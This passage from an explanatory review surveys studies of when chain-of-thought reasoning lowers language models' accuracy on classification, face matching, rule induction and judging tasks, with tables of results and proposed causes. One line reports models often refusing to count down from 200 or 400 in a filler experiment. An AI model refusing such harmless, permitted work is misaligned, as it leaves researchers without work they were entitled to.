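The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a drop of 36.3 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. This figure is the difference between two models on a random subset of 440 problems, where o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so its score without reasoning is unknown. GPT-4o also did better on this subset than on the full set, where it scored 87.5%.

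A side experiment gives an idea of how much of the gap is due to reasoning. On 440 problems from ten grammars, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, 62.5% with reasoning and 64.6% with tree of thoughts. The direct score is identical to the one in the o1-preview comparison, which suggests that both used the same problems. If so, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's own accuracy by 31.5 points, and the switch to o1-preview accounts for the other 4.8 points of the gap.

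### Faces

The second task involves matching pictures rather than learning a category. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some participants later spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did an unrelated task. Of those who wrote a description, 38% then picked the robber out of eight similar faces, compared with 64% of the others. Liu and colleagues explain that people recognise a face mostly by how its parts fit together, whereas a description lists the parts one at a time.

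The model version has 500 problems. Each shows one face and five candidates, and the model has to pick the candidate who is the same person. An image generator made all the faces, and those within a problem match on seven traits, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so a list of traits would not identify the right candidate. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | Direct answering | "Let's think step by step" |
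|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 |

The last two rows mean little because both models did worse than guessing with either prompt. The weaker models often answered that every picture showed the same person. The other four losses are statistically significant. In one failure shown in the paper, GPT-4o chose a candidate for its ear shape and hairstyle, although all the candidates had hair of the same length, colour and type.

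To check whether reasoning had made the models lose track of which picture was which, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o only two faces and asked whether they belonged to the same person. Reasoning still lowered its accuracy, from 72% to 62% on 100 problems.

Another variation fits the human explanation less well. A verbal description should have been more useful when the candidates differed in the described traits, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, a bigger loss than on the original problems. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect generalises. It also suggests that something other than the limits of verbal descriptions was lowering accuracy.

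### Vehicles that break the rule

In the third task, the model must learn labels when a tempting rule has exceptions. It goes through a list of ten vehicles, each in class A or class B. Most class A vehicles suit cold climates ("drives on glaciers") and most class B vehicles suit warm ones ("used on safaris"), but two of the ten break this pattern. The transmission, seat covers and number of doors are irrelevant. Each vehicle has a unique licence plate.

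After each guess the model receives the correct answer. It then goes through the list again, in a new order, until it gets all ten right in one pass or has made 15 passes. Every earlier vehicle, guess and correction stays in the prompt. These are the average numbers of passes over 240 lists:

| Model | Direct answering | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
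| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found something similar in people in 2013. Participants who had to explain the classes kept looking for a general rule and learned more slowly, although they explained after each correction, whereas the models reasoned before each guess. GPT-4o seems to have got stuck in the same way. It classified every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass when it answered directly, but with reasoning it was still getting about eight out of ten right after 15 passes, the same as using the climate rule alone.

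This result is less worrying for classification than it looks. From the second pass on, the prompt contains the right label next to each licence plate, so the model only has to look it up, but a classifier rarely receives the same text twice. The first pass, when every vehicle is new, is more like real classification, and there GPT-4o did better with reasoning than without. Liu and colleagues point this out, and add that neither kind of prompt is always better.

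In the same study, reasoning did as well as direct answering when the prompt explicitly told the model to match licence plates. The model could use the plates, but by default it reasoned about the climate instead. A support team might run into this problem with a customer whose tickets are always urgent, whatever the tickets say. The examples would show the pattern, but a chain of thought about a ticket's content could easily miss it.

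### Three tasks without a consistent loss

On the other three tasks, models mostly did not show the effect seen in people. Liu and colleagues attribute each case to something that only people or only models have.

One of these tasks is to spot a contradiction. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found in 2012 that people got worse at this after explaining how two inconsistent statements could both be true. The model version has 3,216 problems. A typical pair would be "If it rains, then it is always the case that the street gets wet" and "It rains, but it is not the case that the street gets wet". On the two larger sets of problems, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from little better than guessing to about 94%, and Llama 3.1 70B's to about 82%. The models' results differ from people's because the people in the original study had no training in logic, while the models' training data includes a great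 deal of it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, however, lost between 4 and 8 points on those sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the human effect, because these two did best when answering directly. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus at direct answering and still gained about 2 points from reasoning.

In the second task, the model looks at two cups of different sizes, one of which contains water. It has to choose how much water the other cup needs so that the water in both reaches the brim at the same angle of tilt. People do better at this when they imagine tilting the cups than when they think in words. Models have no experience of tilting anything, so Liu and colleagues expected reasoning to make no difference. Five models scored between 31% and 42% under the two prompts, and no model's score changed significantly between them. But with only 100 problems, the test could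 easily have missed a loss of several points.

The last task is to choose the best of four apartments. In a 2004 study by Dijksterhuis, people saw 48 statements about the apartments for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did a distracting task. The models got 320 statements and could consult all of them while reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from reasoning, depending on how close the apartments were in quality, and Claude 3 Opus gained 1 to 15. GPT-4o gained only when the best apartment was clearly better than the others. Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 43% to between 5% and 20%, but it often gave no answer after reasoning.

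GPT-4o rated each statement, and the correct apartment was the one whose statements had the highest average score. Finding it requires adding up many small pluses and minuses, so the task is partly arithmetical, and reasoning tends to help with such tasks anyway.

### How good a guide is human failure?

Liu and colleagues tested whether using psychology to choose tasks had turned up more chain-of-thought failures than chance would. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 of Sprague's comparisons between direct answering and chain of thought, and compared these samples with their own 50 results. No sample had as large an average loss in accuracy, and only 11 had as many cases in which chain of thought reduced accuracy.

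I would expect the true odds to be less extreme.

The 50 results come from only six tasks, and different models' results on the same task tend to rise or fall together, so they amount to far fewer than 50 independent findings.

The account of when the parallel fails is plausible, but each part is based on a single task. Liu and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, that adapting the tasks may have removed what made them difficult for people. A model that had to choose an apartment from a limited memory of the statements might do worse after deliberating, just as people did. Liu and colleagues do not claim that models think the way people do, and they recommend the psychological literature only as a place to look for likely failures.

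### Patterns in place of labels

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, ran a broader test of learning from exemplars, with 16 models and nine datasets. Each prompt gives pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, and then a new input. This problem comes from a dataset called List Function:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 |
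| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 |
| 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 | ? |

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero, so the answer is 53, 40, 93. Other datasets use grids of symbols or translation into artificial languages. All of these tasks require the model to infer from examples how inputs relate to outputs. In most of them, the model must construct an output instead of choosing a label from a list, so the results are only indirect evidence about classification.

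Both prompts contained the same exemplars, which showed no reasoning. One prompt asked for the answer without explanation, and the other asked the model to reason first. This setup matches neither of the 2022 designs. Worked exemplars that spelled out the rule might have given very different results.

Each score is an average over the models, in per cent:

| Dataset | Type of material | Direct answering | Reasoning first |
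|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grids | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | Small grids | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | Single rows | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| RAVEN | Symbol puzzles | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| List Function | Lists of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| SCAN | Commands and actions | 62.8 | 60.0 |
| MiniSCAN | Nonsense words | 20.9 | 17.2 |
| COGS | Artificial language | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Direct answering beat chain-of-thought prompting by 5.1 points on average and did better in 126 of the 142 model-dataset pairs. One exception was GPT-4o-mini on SCAN, where reasoning added 6.4 points. More elaborate methods trailed direct answering by wider margins, 9.6 points for tree of thoughts and 8.0 for ReAct, which alternates thoughts with actions and observations.

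Zheng and colleagues varied the number of exemplars from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Function, and the gap widened as they added more. Huang and Wang's results on product reviews, described earlier, suggest the same pattern for real labels.

Some of the gap may come from formatting. Every prompt required the answer in a strict data format, and a long response has more chances to break it. Mistral Small 3 scored 47.5% on 1D-ARC by direct answering, 32.7% with ordinary reasoning and exactly 0% with ReAct. The zero looks more like the result of unreadable output than bad reasoning, and milder formatting problems could have lowered other scores.

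### Sonnets and countdowns

Zheng and colleagues then tried to find out why reasoning hurt. A chain of thought puts a lot of text between the exemplars and the answer, which could weaken the exemplars' influence. To test this without any reasoning, they had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one from a number between 50 and 400 before answering. The recitations ranged from one sonnet (about 150 tokens) to eight (about 1,200), while a normal chain of thought took 150 to 500 tokens.

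Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often refused to count down from 200 or 400. So distance does seem to matter. But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after reciting or counting than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer than the reasoning. The content of the reasoning must therefore have lowered accuracy too.

In the next experiment, the researchers collected each model's chain of thought and placed it before the exemplars, so that it no longer separated them from the answer. They then asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary reasoning, but lower than with direct answering and no reasoning.

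The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini delete any final answer from the reasoning before they moved it, which weakens this result as evidence about distance. A model that has written a wrong answer is likely to repeat it, so part of the improvement may come from the deletion. Testing the edited reasoning in its usual place, after the exemplars, would have separated the two effects.

### Finding a rule and using it

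Reasoning about such a problem involves finding the rule and then applying it. Zheng and colleagues tested these steps separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. In one test the model had to produce the rule behind the examples, and in the other it received the true rule and had to apply it. For List Function, the model wrote its rule as a Python program, which the researchers could run. For MiniSCAN, another model judged the rules, and its judgments matched human ones 97% of the time.

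On both datasets, the models were worse at finding rules than at applying them. On List Function, the share of problems on which a model succeeded at both steps was close to its accuracy with chain of thought, as we would expect if it solved problems by finding a rule and then applying it. On MiniSCAN, the models succeeded at both steps on only 5.32% of problems, but their accuracy with chain of thought was 16.65%. So at least about two thirds of their correct answers must have come on problems where they failed at least one step when the steps were tested separately.

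For example, on the list problem above, Llama-3.1-405B wrote that the rule was to keep numbers that follow a larger number. Its program for this rule would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93. It seems to have picked up the pattern without being able to describe it, much like the people who learned artificial grammars.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that both the written reasoning and unwritten pattern recognition, like that behind direct answers, contribute to the answer. To estimate each one's share, they examined problems that models solved with chain of thought. In these, the stated rule was wrong and the direct answer right 7.5 times as often as the reverse on List Function, and 3.6 times as often on MiniSCAN. These ratios suggest that the unwritten process contributes more, but they come from comparing separate runs. A model that answered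 correctly in a direct run may have reached the same answer another way when it reasoned.

### Reasoning models on the same patterns

A reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the exemplars and try another, which ought to help with finding rules. Zheng and colleagues tested three such models on three of the datasets and compared them with ordinary models that answered directly:

| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
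|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 26.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 23.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| o1-mini | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |

Zheng and colleagues stress that the reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones. The best of them did no better on average than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a comparison within DeepSeek's models is more favourable to reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 averaged only 12.8% on these datasets when prompted to reason. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, averaged 26.8%, about the same as V3's direct answers. Training appears to have recovered most of the accuracy lost through prompted reasoning, at least in this model family.

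### Hidden rules in games

A third study also found that reasoning models struggled to infer unusual rules. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, presented at a 2025 conference, Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack in which some of the rules were new, and asked the models to state the rules. In one version of chess, a piece could move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

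Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right. On the special rules, the four reasoning models consistently did worse than the four ordinary ones. For one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

The pairs are poorly matched, however. The test compared a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and Grok-3-Mini with the full Grok-2. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct.

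The same researchers improved the reasoning models' results by giving them more structured instructions, such as to identify the relevant items first and to keep within 1,000 tokens. In a poker example, a hand of five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. Without this guidance, OpenAI's o3 reasoned for more than two and a half minutes and concluded that hands with fewer duplicates win. With it, o3 reasoned for 59 seconds and identified prime numbers as the deciding factor, but missed that they had to be consecutive.

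Newer models still do not always benefit from reasoning on tasks with exemplars. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with thinking on and off on character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes. With one exemplar, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. However, a model may already have learned what a palindrome is, so these results are better evidence about easy tasks than about learning a new category.

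## Why would writing out reasons lead to a wrong label?

An explanation of the losses has to be consistent with the large gains on arithmetic and coin flips, which have a fairly well understood cause.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

A transformer, the type of network behind all of these language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes every token at once and passes its results to the next layer, so in a single pass the model can take at most as many consecutive steps as it has layers. But when the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the model can build on it using all its layers again.

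Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰ if it answers at once. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of ones, is outside AC⁰. Wei's coin-flip task is a version of parity, since a coin that starts heads up ends heads up only after an even number of flips.

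However, a transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, and the model looks up earlier tokens as inputs to the next gate. Li and colleagues explain that dots did not help in Wei's ablation because a row of dots records no intermediate results.

The chain has to be long enough to add computational power. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within AC⁰, because a circuit could check all the possible chains in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a logarithmic chain adds little, while a chain that grows in proportion to the input adds power on sequential problems.

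Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on such problems. One problem required the model to combine a series of shuffles of five items and answer with a number from 1 to 5. Accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing, without a chain, but even shallow models did far better with one. Models that were trained on the intermediate results but couldn't write them down did worse than models that could, so the chain did more than supply extra training information.

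That task has five possible labels, so writing out reasons can improve accuracy even when the answer is a label. Whether it does depends on whether finding the label takes a long series of steps. A few words show that "a moving, beautifully acted film" is praise, and a model can pick them up in one pass. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't show exactly which short texts need a chain of thought, but it gives no reason to expect a gain on this one.

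In Li's framework, transformers with a chain of thought can solve everything that transformers without one can solve, so the framework gives no reason to expect reasoning to lower accuracy. If a real model does worse after reasoning, the cause must be what it writes or how it uses that text.

### Eight changed labels

Guo and colleagues list eight texts whose label changed between direct answering and reasoning. Four labels became wrong and four became right. Here they are, with the longer texts summarised:

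| Text | Correct label | Direct answer | After reasoning | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" | Human | Human | Description | Step-by-step instruction |
| "What river in the US is known as the Big Muddy?" | Location | Location | Entity | Self-consistency |
| An Indian state sets up wireless internet kiosks | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech | World | Tree of thoughts |
| The US Supreme Court hears a case on wine sales between states | Business | Business | World | Graph of thoughts |
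| "What is the deepest lake in the US?" | Location | Entity | Location | Step-by-step instruction |
| "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers." | Ironic | Not ironic | Ironic | Step-by-step instruction |
| A film is less "cloying or preachy" than similar Christian films | Positive | Negative | Positive | Step-by-step instruction |
| A broadcaster gives Republican committees free air time | World | Business | World | Bagging of cues |

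(Graph of thoughts resembles tree of thoughts, but its branches can merge.)

Guo and colleagues think that in the first four cases, the model had already found the right label from obvious words, and further reasoning drew it towards less relevant ideas. In the other four, the label depended on something the text only implied. This is plausible, but they chose the cases as illustrations and printed only the labels, not the reasoning chains, so readers can't tell from these cases what went wrong.

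Two of the spoiled labels are hardly mistakes in ordinary English. A good answer to the Lincoln question would be a description, and a river is an entity as well as a place. The dataset has its own conventions for such questions, and a model that writes out reasons based on the everyday meaning of the labels can choose one that breaks those conventions.

### Cues that are hard to put into words

If some cues are hard to put into words, a model that writes out its reasons will mention the cues that are easy to name, and it may base its label on those. Accuracy should then fall most on tasks where people judge by feel, as in the experiments with faces and artificial grammars.

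Ordinary text classification doesn't fit the prediction well. Most of the nine models in Guo's benchmark lost accuracy on question types, where a word like "who" or "where" nearly determines the label, but only two lost accuracy on sarcasm. Reasoning also corrected the label for the tweet about trousers, whose irony depends mostly on tone. Sentiment is a poor candidate too, because Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, treat it as a task that can be explained well by quoting the relevant words.

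This explanation is also incomplete, because the original text stays in the prompt and a model that fails to describe a cue can still use it. For the label to go wrong, the written description has to influence it more than the cue does. A direct test would insert a description that omits the cue and measure how far the label follows the description. The face and grammar experiments did not include this test, so their results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it.

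### A wrong step near the start

A model that writes something false early in its reasoning may then choose a label that fits it. For instance, if the Lincoln chain began by calling the question a request for a description, the wrong label would follow almost automatically. If this explanation is right, putting the reasoning after the label should remove the harm.

Ye and Durrett ran that comparison in May 2022, when most of the evidence for chain of thought came from arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. One of their tasks was E-SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the second sentence calls her his grandmother. The label is "neither", because she may not be. Each prompt had 32 exemplars, with explanations before the labels, after them or not at all. These are the accuracies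 in per cent:

| Model | Label only | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 (original) | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Text-davinci-001's accuracy fell by 15 points when it wrote the explanation first, but did not fall when it wrote the explanation last. The exemplars contained explanations in both conditions, so most of the drop must have come from the model writing its own explanation before choosing. The differences for OPT and the original GPT-3 are small compared with the variation between sets of exemplars. The newest model, text-davinci-002, became more accurate when it explained first. Ye and Durrett could not say why, because OpenAI had not published how the model differed from its predecessor.

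The order test shows that the written text affects the answer, but not that false statements in it cause wrong answers. The researchers also checked the explanations against the source text and found that false explanations tended to come with wrong answers. For example, in a question about a manga series, the right passage gave 24 volumes and a distracting passage gave 64 for something else. The model wrote 64 in its explanation and then gave it as the answer.

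A match between false explanations and wrong answers is weak evidence that the explanations cause the errors. On a set of artificial puzzles, the truth of text-davinci-001's explanation matched the correctness of its answer 66.5% of the time when the explanation came first, and 89.6% when it came last and could not have influenced the answer. All four models showed a closer match when the explanation came last. A false explanation and a wrong answer can evidently both come from misreading the same text, without either causing the other.

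A stronger test would correct the false statement and let the model continue. Wei's calculator did something similar for arithmetic and fixed few of PaLM's wrong answers, but misread facts are a different kind of error.

### One chain in place of many

When a model answers directly, it assigns each label a probability, and those probabilities can reflect several readings of the text. A chain of thought usually develops one reading, and the label then depends on it. If this is why accuracy falls, reasoning should make the label probabilities more extreme, and combining several chains should recover some of the lost accuracy.

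Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much the spread of a model's ratings narrows when it explains itself first. They had models rate the quality of other models' responses from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation first, and recorded the probability of each rating. On the RewardBench benchmark, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The spread was smaller with an explanation for both models and in all three rating formats they report.

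They then used the ratings to predict which of two responses people preferred. Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when they took the mean of the rating probabilities, but by only 1.4 when they took the most probable rating. The second figure is more relevant to most classifiers, which output only their top label. A narrower spread also does no harm if the probabilities concentrate on the right answer. When the smaller models compared two responses directly and named the better one, explaining first usually helped a great deal.

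The lost spread in scores matters more when a classifier has to produce a graded score. An operator who wants very few false alarms sets a high threshold, so the score must separate fairly certain cases from very certain ones. In safety and hallucination detection, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce recall when very few false alarms are allowed. Scores bunched near 0 and 1 are one possible reason.

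### What self-consistency restores

Self-consistency puts back some of the variety. In the original version, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the model receives ordinary worked exemplars and writes 40 chains, with sampling in place of greedy decoding. The procedure then ignores the reasoning and counts the answers:

ŷ = argmax over y of the number of chains that end in y

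The share of chains that end in y estimates the probability of that label, averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written. In the earlier notation, this average is the sum over z of p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

One example in the paper is the question of whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the US. In its greedy chain, PaLM stated without support that it is and answered "yes". In two sampled chains, PaLM compared the city with Albany, New York, and correctly answered "no", although its population figures were slightly off. The greedy chain is not necessarily more reliable than the sampled ones. When the researchers weighted each chain's vote by its length-adjusted probability, the results hardly changed, because the model gave the chains similar probabilities.

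Ye and Durrett's results prompted the team to try voting on tasks where reasoning might hurt. These are PaLM 540B's accuracies:

| Task | Direct answering | One chain | Vote over chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI (three labels) | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 (a harder version of E-SNLI's task) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

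On E-SNLI and RTE, a single chain scored about five points below the direct baseline, and a vote across several chains recovered slightly more than that loss. Only the number of chains and the sampling changed, so those changes caused the recovery. Many of the single-chain errors must have been chance errors on examples where most other chains led to the right label. The direct baseline had no vote, though, so some of the voted chains' 2.6-point lead over it on E-SNLI could come from voting alone.

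Voting can't help when most chains make the same mistake. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, voting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on question types from 76.4% with one chain to 85.1%, above the 82.2% from direct answering. But on the same task, it increased GPT-4o-mini's loss relative to direct answering from 1.5 points to 3.3. The wrong label for the Big Muddy question also came from a vote.

### A pull towards one label

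Persistent errors of that kind could mean that reasoning favours a particular label. A model told to look for reasons will usually find some, and reasons may be easier to find for "sarcastic" than for "not sarcastic", or for "positive" than for "neutral". Most of the errors should then be wrong uses of the favoured label. Accuracy would depend on the mix of labels in the test set, and voting would help little.

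Several earlier results fit this explanation. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B flagged far more tweets as sarcastic, and voting recovered only a small part of its lost accuracy. GPT-4.1 moved neutral financial news into the other two categories. In the table of changed labels, all three news items moved to "World", which was wrong for the wireless kiosks and the wine case but right for the political donation. Nearly every news story involves a government or a country, so a model that keeps looking for connections may well choose "World". However, three hand-picked items, each from a different method, are a very small sample.

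The main alternative to a pull towards one label is the wording of the prompt, which may account for about half of GPT-4.1's lost accuracy on financial news. An experimenter could test between the two explanations by offsetting the favoured label's probability after the chain of thought and checking whether accuracy returns. The studies of sarcasm and financial news did not include this test, and the evidence for a pull towards one label comes from patterns in their scores.

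### Reasoning past the right answer

Reasoning models write much longer chains, which gives them more chances to abandon a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call abandoning a correct answer "harmful overthinking" in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They distinguish it from "verbose overthinking", which wastes tokens but leaves the answer right.

To detect it, they cut a finished chain at each line break and added a fixed sentence announcing that the model had found the answer, which forced it to give one. If the answer was right at some point but wrong at the end, they counted the chain as harmful. These are the results on the GPQA science questions:

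| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| InternS1 | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |

On about a fifth of the questions, both models reached the right answer while reasoning but then changed it. Reasoning still greatly improved their accuracy overall.

No one could achieve the score in the last column in practice, because finding the stopping point requires knowing the right answer. The score also counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options at ten checkpoints and again at the end. The chance that it picks the right option at least once and then finishes wrong is (1 − 0.75¹⁰) × 0.75, or about 71%. Real chains don't change answers this randomly, but the example shows that some of the measured harm could be wavering between answers.

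Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should produce more harmful cases on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but they found a rate of 0.11 on multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on open ones. That is a fair point, although the open questions may also have been harder. Lucky guesses would be even more common with only two labels, so their method would need a control for them before anyone used it on a sentiment classifier.

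Ending each chain once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the length of the chains by about half, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. An answer that has stopped changing is often wrong, and some chains need the later steps to correct it.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, varied how much the models reasoned. Their multiple-choice questions ask what one character believes about another's beliefs, in up to four layers. On the hardest of three benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% with unrestricted thinking and 70.6% when the researchers cut its thinking off at 1,500 tokens.

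However, their setup limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever that setting was adjustable. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,048 tokens. Some of the "overthinking" may therefore be answers that the limit cut off. Stopping the thinking at 1,500 tokens would have left room for an answer. Effort also made almost no difference on the two easier benchmarks, and a moderate chain of thought helped the ordinary models on the hard one.

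### If the written reasons did not produce the label

These explanations assume that the chain at least partly causes the label. But a model might settle on a label while reading the text and then write reasons to fit it. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call a chain "unfaithful" when it diverges from the model's internal computation.

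Sometimes the label visibly contradicts the written reasons. Asked which of two men was older, text-davinci-001 correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered "George Atzerodt". On Ye and Durrett's artificial puzzles, the model's answer followed from its explanation only 64.8% of the time when the explanation came first, compared with 95.2% when it came last, presumably because a model can easily fit reasons to an answer it has already given. Agreement between a chain and its label therefore doesn't prove that the reasons came first.

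But an unfaithful chain can still change the label. The order test on E-SNLI shows that the text had an effect, whether or not the model followed its logic. A paragraph about governments might make "World" more probable just by repeating related words. The proposed causes differ in how much they depend on the model following its own argument:

| Proposed cause | What experimenters have changed | If the stated reasons did not decide the label |
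|---|---|---|
| Cues that are hard to put into words | Whether the model reasons, but not which cues it mentions | The explanation fails, since an unmentioned cue could still decide |
| A wrong step near the start | The order of explanation and label | The false statement is a symptom, and correcting it might change nothing |
| One chain in place of many | Whether there is a chain, and how many | It survives, because any text can tip the probabilities |
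| A pull towards one label | Nothing that isolates the pull | It survives, because wording alone could cause the pull |
| Reasoning past the right answer | Where the chain ends and how long it runs | It is uncertain, because a forced answer may not be one the model had reached |

The uncertainty in the last row may explain an apparent conflict between findings. According to Hu and colleagues, research on reflection has found that models re-examining their work mostly confirm their first answer. Caldarella and colleagues found frequent changes, but they forced answers from unfinished chains, often before the model would have offered one. Both findings can be true if models waver before committing to an answer but seldom change it afterwards.

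To find the cause of a single error, such as the one on the Lincoln question, an experimenter could first sample 40 chains. If only a few end in "description", the original chain was an unlucky sample. If most do, the experimenter could check whether other "who" questions also get that label. The experimenter could then rewrite the sentence that first mentions a description and let the model continue from there, to test whether the label depended on that sentence.
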